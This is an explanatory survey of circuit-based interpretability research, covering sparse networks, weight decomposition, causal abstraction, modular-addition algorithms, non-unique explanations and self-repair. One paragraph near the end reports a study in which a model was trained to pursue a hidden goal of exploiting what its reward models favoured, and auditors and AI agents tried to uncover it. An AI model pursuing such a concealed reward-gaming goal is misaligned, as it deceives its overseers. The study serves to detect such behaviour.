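A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end with `]` or `]]`. Its simplified version has seven nodes and four edges. One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head attends almost equally to every token, so it averages the detector's output over the text. A later head promotes `]]` if this average exceeds a threshold.

Averaging is a poor way to count. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15:

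| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both errors and then produced them. The unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and its failures varied with the strength of the averaged signal. This successful prediction is much better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because it was about inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

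Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use a similar average. This does not establish that they share a circuit with the sparse network, because a different mechanism could also get worse as lists get longer.

The researchers chose examples that seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. The six channels in the fuller bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and supporting parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They thought this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task to guide them.

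### Cost and bridges

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. Making a model sparser improves its interpretability but reduces its ability, while making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Neurons with several roles also reappeared on harder tasks, though there were fewer of them than in dense models.

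To connect these findings to ordinary networks, the researchers trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one. At each attention and MLP layer, a *bridge* translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training also includes mixed runs that start in one model, finish in the other, and have to reproduce the dense model's predictions.

They then used the sparse model to control the dense one. On a prompt with a double quotation mark, they set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark, then used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second task, they tried to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True`, which should be followed by a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply. These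 experiments used four-layer models and changed one channel at a time. They show that the bridge can translate some information that both models represent, but not that the models compute or use that information in the same way.

### Explaining one weight at a time

If sparse networks are more legible, their individual weights should be easier to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on MLP weights without first choosing a task. They removed one weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program that picks out such tokens.

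A good description should cover the tokens where the weight matters and exclude the rest. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If the researchers restore it only on tokens where the program applies, the loss falls to 2.002, so the description recovers 80% of the effect. If they instead restore it only on the other tokens, the loss falls to 2.009, so those tokens account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and the program applies to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test requires the description to hold up reliably across ten samples of new text.

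| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15% |
| Second sparse model | simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design as the second | simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | varied text | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training text. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable description, but more than four in five nonzero weights in both sparse models still lacked one. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

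### Splitting trained weights into components

*Parameter decomposition* looks for legible parts in the weights of an ordinary network after training. Unlike a transcoder, it does not replace the network's layers with a different kind of layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

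Each piece takes the dot product of the input with v and multiplies u by the result. If v is (1, 0, 2), u is (0, 3) and the input is (1, 5, 1), the dot product is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 and the output is (0, 9). A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method, called VPD, looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

VPD also requires that the unneeded pieces can be removed in *any* combination without changing the output. This rules out inventing a separate piece for every training text, each designed to reproduce the model's answer on that text alone. Keeping only the right piece would give perfect results, but we would learn nothing about the network from such pieces, and leaving some of the others switched on would ruin the output. VPD trains against random combinations and against *adversarial* ones, which a search procedure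 selects to do as much damage as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Giving VPD more capacity did not make it split pieces further, whereas transcoders kept adding features. Some pieces also spanned several attention heads. For example, one query piece and one key piece together produced attention to recent tokens in several heads, so studying each head separately would have revealed only parts of this mechanism.

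The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the pieces that VPD marked as important, the model predicted text no better than the original model did after about 12% of its training computation. The output held up moderately well under 20 steps of adversarial search but broke down after 320.

A small circuit can pass a standard faithfulness test while leaving out parts that the model depends on. In one example, the model is given "< u , v" and assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing ">". A graph of 14 pieces predicted the bracket when the researchers switched off everything outside it in the ordinary way, but it failed completely under adversarial ablation. A larger graph, found by adversarial search, included attention pieces in the second layer. Removing these pieces from the original model cut the probability to 0.015, but removing them from the graph under the ordinary test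 left it at about 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples did better and had fewer side effects, even though the researchers had chosen a favourable case for their edit. They acknowledge that their graphs record how strongly one piece influenced another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

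VPD has not transferred easily to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B. They then gave a language model five texts, four of which activated the same piece of the matrix, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It picked correctly 20% of the time, no better than chance. With their own method, which links each piece of the matrix to a feature in the model's activations, the score was 62%. Their method also recovered pieces that match several known steps in the Mary-and-John task, such as detecting the repeated name and steering attention away from it. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so replacement and decomposition partly overlap.

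Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, split a weight matrix into the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. They needed less than 1% of the data that transcoders and VPD used, and their circuits reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity with fewer connections. Fewer connections do not guarantee, however, that a person can describe what each unit does. They tested single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, and in GPT-2 small they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once. Because small errors can add up across that many matrices, they retrained the nonzero values to predict text. The retraining rewarded good predictions rather than agreement with the original weights, so the result is again partly a substitute for the original model.

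## When a circuit shows which algorithm a network runs

A circuit that still produces a behaviour after researchers have ablated everything else is sufficient for that behaviour. Researchers usually want a stronger conclusion, that the network runs a particular algorithm. That inference needs five premises:

1. The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on the tested inputs.
2. The intact model relies on this circuit, and not on another route that the ablation shut off.
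3. The model handles all the tested inputs in the same way.
4. Each variable in the proposed algorithm corresponds to particular activations, and changing those activations has the effect that the algorithm predicts.
5. No rival algorithm meets the same standard.

A faithfulness score supports the first premise, and a completeness score helps with the second. We can't tell from either score whether the inputs share a mechanism or whether the proposed algorithm is the right one. Researchers often write as if there were no rival explanations, though they seldom say so outright. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) lists papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task, including Wang and colleagues' study of the Mary-and-John sentences.

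### Swapping values in a network and an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a framework for testing whether an algorithm describes what happens inside a network. The algorithm passes if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) builds such descriptions with three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values. An analyst might ignore most of the neurons, treat two others as one variable, and count activations of 0.9 and 1.1 as the same value.

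The analyst also needs a *mapping* that translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. A mapping is *consistent* if running a step of the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating first and then running the corresponding step of the algorithm.

Suppose the task is to count how many of three binary inputs, A, B and C, are 1. One algorithm adds A and B, then adds C, while another adds B and C, then adds A. Both give the correct count for all eight possible inputs. The network has two hidden neurons, h = ReLU(A + B) and g = ReLU(C), and its output is h + g.

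An *interchange intervention* can tell the algorithms apart. The researcher runs the network on a source input, saves the value of h, and inserts it into a run on a base input. The researcher then makes the matching swap in each algorithm and compares the outputs. With (1, 0, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 1) as the source, the results are:

| System | Value saved from the source | Output on the base after the swap |
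|---|---|---|
| Network, swapping h | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Algorithm that adds A and B first | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Algorithm that adds B and C first | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Eight inputs make 64 pairs, and the algorithm that adds A and B first agrees with the network on all of them, so its IIA is 1. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this an exact abstraction and anything lower an approximate one, which is the most researchers can realistically expect with large language models.

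The other algorithm agrees on 24 of the 64 pairs, an IIA of 0.375, although h never holds B + C. An intermediate score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. If the network had a third neuron that recorded B + C but had no outgoing connections, mapping that neuron to B + C would look perfectly consistent in ordinary runs. Swapping its activation would expose the error, because the output would not change and the IIA would again be 0.375.

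In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers can then translate the activations into new coordinates, swap values there, and translate back. Distributed Alignment Search uses gradient descent to find suitable coordinates. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that such swaps can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, so a successful swap may misrepresent the mechanism.

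### The Clock

Modular addition has become the standard test case because researchers can check every possible input. It gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task and supported their account with ablations. The algorithm they found, later named the *Clock*, has three steps:

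1. Place each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Add the angles of a and b, using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer.

With p = 12 and k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The angles of 10 and 3 are 300 and 90 degrees. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87. A second circle with k = 5 widens the gap, because the right answer still scores 1 on it while the neighbours score −0.87. Over both circles, the right answer totals 2 and the best wrong answer totals 1. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and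 eight frequencies.

Step 2 multiplies quantities that depend on the two inputs. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the values it copies by weights that also depend on the input.

### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention. Others had constant attention weights, so attention could not multiply the inputs' representations, but these networks also learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust finding across studies of modular addition. Seeing a circle therefore doesn't reveal what the network does with it.

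The networks with constant attention average the two points on the circle:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

where E_a is the point for a. The average lies inside the circle, halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the position of the midpoint identifies the sum. The MLP layer then doubles the angle, and the score of answer c becomes

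|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

Zhong and colleagues call this the *Pizza* because the lines divide the disc into slices. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that averaging, unlike adding angles, is linear in the embeddings. The Pizza requires only one nonlinear operation, an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

The extra factor in the formula makes the Pizza unreliable when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock with one frequency, the right answer gets these scores:

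| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 | 0 |

On a clock face, 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores 0. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

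Two further tests separated the algorithms. In the Pizza algorithm, both inputs should affect the output in the same way. The average similarity between their gradients was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention. The researchers then isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared the resulting logits with each algorithm's formula. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75%.

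Testing only one hypothesis can lead to the wrong algorithm. A researcher who knew only the Clock would have found the expected circle and a formula that accounted for 75% of the network's output, and would have wrongly concluded that the network used the Clock.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP layer's output for every input, which confirmed that the layer doubles the angle but did not show how. The paper proposes that the neurons do this by numerical integration, approximating an integral with a sum of many small pieces.

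### One description for both

Researchers have tried more than once to find a single algorithm behind such results. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) extended the Clock to other operations, including combining two ways of reordering a list. Stander and colleagues then reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions, but reported an incompatible algorithm based on sorting the reorderings into sets called *cosets*.

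*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions learned by plain MLPs all approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

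On this account, each frequency narrows down the answer. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, a neuron's response repeats every six numbers, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, no such exact grouping exists, and the neuron responds most strongly to one answer and more weakly to answers a few steps away. Neurons with other frequencies favour other sets of answers, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and measurements of all three kinds of network fit this prediction well.

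This is a real regularity, but it doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to see two algorithms. McCracken and colleagues compare their account to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. As with the hand-built XOR networks, whether there is one algorithm or two depends on which operations count as basic. Predicting the networks' errors requires the finer description, because the shared one leaves out that one network does badly with numbers on opposite sides of a circle while another doesn't.

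### Tens of thousands of explanations for XOR

Clock and Pizza networks at least behave differently under the right tests. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual standards for a good explanation always pick out just one. They trained an MLP to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that the network was small enough for a computer to list every possible circuit.

They tried both of the field's main strategies. The first finds a circuit and then interprets it. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed. For each one, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. They tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect mappings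 for both, in several places. In total, 159 mappings had a perfect IIA, not counting those that another mapping already covered.

One neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and its activation is 0 when neither is active, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the analyst reads any activation above 0.5 as "true", but AND if the cut-off is 1.5. Each choice affects how later neurons can be interpreted, so the number of possible interpretations multiplies quickly.

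The example also shows that part of the problem comes from the setup. The natural description of this neuron is that it counts the active inputs, but Méloux and colleagues allowed only variables with two values. Allowing more values would remove this ambiguity, though it could introduce others. They also required only that a circuit be sufficient, and a network with spare routes will contain many sufficient circuits. A test of completeness would probably reject many of the 85.

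Neither point is enough to dismiss the results, because the algorithm-first search used interchange interventions, which are much stricter than a sufficiency test. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

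By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added task up to about four, after which they found no significant change. A language model is far larger than these networks but also has far more tasks, so nobody can extrapolate from these opposing trends with much confidence.

In one experiment, a larger MLP trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers have any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

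### Different circuits, same computation

Finding several circuits for one behaviour does not necessarily mean that a network runs several algorithms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in language models with their sequence-copying task, varying only how common the copied words were. They used five conditions: four frequency bands and a control set that matched natural word frequencies. They ran the circuit search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

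Two circuits for words in the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. These differences made the circuits look specialised, as if the models copied rare and common words in different ways.

The researchers checked this by running each circuit on the other bands. They started from the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges unique to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% as large as the gain on the band the edges came from. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest.

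Most of the apparent specialisation was noise from the search. Between 87% and 93% of the edges unique to a band appeared in only one of three searches. In Pythia-1.4B, three searches on the same band shared only 21–27% of their edges, yet the resulting circuits worked about equally well on one another's test data.

Many studies use a lenient scoring method that keeps every outgoing edge of the chosen components. This method would have hidden these results. It raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

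Bayat Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions, in which they took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt in one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But the swap worked best in later layers, where the model may already have found the word. The result may therefore show only that the models store their answers in a common format across bands, not that they find them in the same way.

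A failure to find differences is only informative if the method can detect them. The researchers therefore built a positive control, a task with two rules and a cue at the start of each prompt. Depending on the cue, a small transformer had to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six trained networks, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. The same search found circuits for different rules with an overlap of 0.21, where 1 means identical edges, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. The edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other at all.

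The control makes the main result much more convincing, but the control is artificial and has an unusually clean split. The study also treats each edge as the same at every token position, so it could miss differences between positions. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement showed the same broad pattern.

Finding a second circuit doesn't refute an algorithm if the two circuits do the same job, and an analyst can check whether they do. In the harder cases in the XOR study, different *algorithms* fit the same network.

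### One task, several mechanisms

The reverse problem is a single circuit that combines several mechanisms. Arithmetic in language models is a likely example. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general procedure. For example, when a model adds 36 and 59, one heuristic might promote every answer between 90 and 99, and another might promote every answer that ends in 5. Neither heuristic can compute the sum alone, but 95 is the only answer that both promote. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 would be consistent with this explanation.

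If each heuristic covers some sums and not others, a circuit for "addition" will include all of them and may be highly faithful, although there is no single algorithm for it to reveal. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates the danger with a deliberate mixture. Half of the prompts were sums, and half asked the model to recall which object was in which box. The two tasks use different mechanisms in Llama 3.1 8B, since the circuit for either one scored poorly on the other:

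| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scored at least as well as the specialised ones, and a researcher could not have told from its scores that it contained two mechanisms. Nearly all of its edges came from one or both of the specialised circuits.

The study then looked for the same thing within single tasks. It compared 136 pairs of task variants, drawn from four tasks, across three models. Some variants used three names instead of two, for example, or a passive sentence instead of an active one. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. In one of the box tasks, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own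 variant and 0.27 when the model had to recall the eighth object.

The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other plus extra parts. All nine comparisons of copying tasks worked in both directions, which agrees with what Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. None of the five arithmetic pairs failed in both directions, but we can infer little about heuristics from this, since a heuristic tied to particular numbers could appear in every format.

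Circuits in the seven pairs also had only slightly less structural overlap than the others, with a median of 0.45 compared with about 0.55. Both studies therefore support testing circuits on each other's inputs and giving less weight to how similar their diagrams look.

To separate mechanisms without knowing them in advance, the researchers grouped prompts by which edges seemed to matter for each and searched for a circuit in every group. This grouping largely separated the two variants in all seven clear cases. The circuits also divided cleanly by variant in four of those cases, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random. In the less extreme cases, this grouping was not consistently better than random splitting.

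Two prompts can use the same parts of a network but compute the answer differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same name-mover head kept its general role across sentence templates but received different signals.

### Certifying a circuit

If a search returns a different circuit whenever the prompts change a little, one remedy is to keep only the parts that survive such changes. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a mathematical guarantee. Their method works with any search algorithm:

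1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and repeat this to get 1,000 smaller datasets.
2. Run the search on each one and record how often it selects each component.
3. Keep a component if the search selects it more than a fraction τ of the time. Leave it out if the search rejects it that often, or if neither result is consistent enough.

With 99.9% confidence, a decision to keep or reject a component will then stay the same after up to r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example and

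r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

In the main experiments with images, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. The formula gives 1.17 for these values, so the guarantee covers one change. Larger datasets allow more deletion and guarantees that cover up to 59 changes.

The method also produced smaller circuits. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, it reached perfect accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while the ordinary search needed 30%. On a set of photographs that are very hard for classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and its certified circuits 94%. The image results are less useful for explanation, because a circuit that succeeds where the network fails doesn't describe how the network behaves. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit strongly biased towards that class would score well regardless of the picture.

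Stability also doesn't establish which algorithm a network runs. If a dataset always mixes two mechanisms, a stable search will return the same mixture every time, and a stable circuit can still have hundreds of interpretations. Hadad and colleagues (2026) certify a different property, that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to its input. Their proofs need exact verification software, which has limited them to small image classifiers.

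### Whether the explanation has to be unique

One response to these results, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied to the warning about dormant pathways partly on these grounds, arguing that explanations found with Distributed Alignment Search still serve both purposes. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

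The comparison works only if the rival explanations make the same predictions. The Clock and the Pizza make different ones, because only the Pizza implies weak scores for numbers on opposite sides of a circle. An engineer who needs to turn off a behaviour on familiar inputs can often ignore such differences, but they matter for predicting how the network will behave in unfamiliar situations, because explanations that agree on every tested input may differ on others. For example, the two hand-built XOR networks give different outputs when both inputs are 0.5.

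Others would set a stricter standard. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues question why one more node should rule out an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in applying causal abstraction in full, which would require an explanation to account for all the states of the network and the analyst to have causal evidence for leaving any component out. The adversarial ablations used by Bushnaq and colleagues are a step toward this standard, since they penalise a circuit for depending on parts it is supposed to exclude. Most circuits in language models would probably not meet such a standard.

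A third option is to combine tests that can fail in different ways, as Vilas and colleagues recommend. Zhong and colleagues compared the gradients, the pattern of scores and the effect of isolating a circle, and all three supported the Pizza algorithm. Predictions about new inputs are especially valuable. For example, Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict which lists the model would get wrong.

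The case for the Pizza is also strong because it explained the network better than a specific alternative did. Mathematicians can suggest plausible alternatives for modular addition, but Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test for most of what a language model does, so researchers can test only the ones they think of.

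## Whether circuit analysis can explain large models

Most of the detailed circuits published so far come from small models or from narrow tasks in larger ones. Critics doubt that the approach will explain the models people actually use, for four reasons: it takes too much work and explains too little, networks keep working when parts are missing, complex behaviour has to be explained with high-level concepts, and simpler methods are more useful in practice. These objections need different answers, since a faster way to find circuits would help with the first but not the third.

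### Effort and coverage

Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that finding circuits required considerable manual effort, which limited the approach. At the time, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind had carried out the main test of circuit analysis in a large model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* reports their work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

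Lieberum and colleagues chose to study multiple-choice questions. To answer one, the model has to work out which option is right and then produce the letter beside it. They studied only the second step, so their work left out most of what makes such questions hard.

The standard tools worked at this size. The researchers measured direct contributions to the logits, inspected attention patterns and patched activations to narrow the search to a small set of heads and MLP layers that determine the output letter. One group, the *correct letter heads*, attends from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raises that letter's logit.

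The researchers had more trouble working out how these heads recognise the right letter. On ordinary questions, they could compress the heads' queries, keys and values into far fewer dimensions without hurting performance. The compressed versions seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "third item". If so, when the third option is right, the query stands for "third", matches the key at C, and makes the head copy C. The heads should then work just as well when random letters replace A to D. When the researchers tested this, list position explained only part of what the heads did. The methods for finding the components had scaled up, but the explanation of what the components did was incomplete, even for a step as simple as naming a letter.

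By the end of 2026, finding the components takes much less labour. Gradient-based attribution can rank every component from a few passes through the model, and researchers can trace single neurons in models with 8 billion parameters. AI agents now do some of the interpretation too. Researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for agents to run, which Google DeepMind's December 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts among the field's real achievements. Goodfire has since used agents to describe neurons. Cammarata wants agents to explain whole circuits as well, and to run the experiments that test each explanation.

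AI agents have also tried a harder task, discovering a model's hidden goal. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue such a goal, which was to do whatever the scoring models used in its training supposedly rewarded. Four teams who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. When Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents, a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents questioned the model and looked at SAE features, so these results are evidence about automated investigation in general, not about circuits in particular.

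Someone still has to check the explanations that agents write. An agent that described 95% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B correctly would leave about 23,000 wrong descriptions mixed in with the right ones. Known circuits are a poor test of an agent's skill, because an agent that finds the heads behind the Mary-and-John sentences may have read about them in its training data. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as a research direction with its own governance concerns and propose guardrails.

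Making circuit analysis more efficient has done less to increase how much of a model's behavior it can explain. About 200 neurons are enough to explain a choice between two verb forms, but preserving all of a model's next-token predictions can take hundreds of thousands. Google DeepMind points out that the behavior to be explained is also changing, because models now rely more on sampled text, multi-turn conversations, and tool use as agents. A circuit describes one forward pass, which produces one token. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts, the action depends on 20,000 passes, and each pass after the first takes the previously generated tokens as input.

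This problem is a little less severe than the number suggests, because anyone can read the text between the passes. An analyst might need a circuit only for the few passes where the model made an important choice. But the analyst would first have to find those passes, and the written reasoning may leave out what mattered. The objection about labour is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023, but the objection about coverage is still nearly as strong.

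### Missing layers and backup heads

Zou and colleagues also make the stronger claim that circuits are unlikely to explain neural networks fully, even in principle. Their main evidence is that some networks still work after whole layers are removed.

The classic experiment comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). A residual network, or ResNet, is an image classifier whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, much as a transformer's do. The researchers deleted single blocks from a 110-layer ResNet, and most deletions barely changed its error rate. In VGG, an older design in which each layer's output replaces the previous one's, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

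Zou and colleagues connect this to *iterative refinement*, the idea that each layer slightly improves a shared estimate instead of carrying out its own step. They cite similar findings in language models and call the evidence "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition".

That conclusion does not follow from the ResNet experiment, which Veit and colleagues themselves explained with pathways. A signal can go through each block or skip it, so each block doubles the number of paths, and deleting a block halves it. The 110-layer network has 54 blocks and therefore 2⁵⁴ paths, about 18 quadrillion, so deleting a block still leaves 9 quadrillion. VGG has only one path, so any deletion breaks it. Veit and colleagues also found that most of the training signal in the ResNet came through paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. Like a circuit, this explanation describes a network by the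 connections between its parts. But nobody could draw a circuit with quadrillions of paths, so the experiment does give a reason to doubt that small circuits exist for everything a network does.

How robust a language model appears also depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Average accuracy can hide a layer's specialised role. If a model needs a layer only for a skill that affects 1% of its predictions, deleting that layer lowers accuracy by at most 1 percentage point, even if the skill disappears.

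*Self-repair* is a different kind of robustness, in which later components make up for one that researchers have ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named it *The Hydra Effect*, after the monster that grew new heads. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer often compensated. They also found late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the most likely token. They saw self-repair even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation for backup heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout explained the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

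Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the head's original effect. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair.

The first is layer normalisation, which can repair up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Suppose two heads each write (3, 0) to the stream, and everything else writes (0, 4). The stream is then (6, 4), with a length of about 7.2. Dividing by the length makes the first number 0.83, and each head supplies 0.42 of it. If a researcher removes one head, the stream becomes (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the first number after division is 0.6. This is a fall of 0.23 instead of 0.42, although no other component has changed what it writes.

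The second mechanism, which they call *anti-erasure*, involves small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. For example, a head might add 4 to a logit, and a later neuron might detect this and subtract 1.5. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 2.5 instead of 4.

Both mechanisms, like the backup name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, are easy to describe in terms of parts and connections. A hospital's wiring diagram includes its emergency generator, so an engineer can use it to see why the lights stay on when someone cuts the mains. Similarly, backup components show that a circuit is incomplete if it contains only the parts active in normal operation, but they don't show that the network lacks circuits.

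Self-repair makes circuits harder to find and verify. Google DeepMind lists it among the obstacles to reverse-engineering because it prevents researchers from getting clean information from interventions. When researchers ablate a part, the effect they measure combines the loss of that part with the network's response to the loss. They can hold later heads at their original values, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did, but this puts the network in a state it would never reach on its own.

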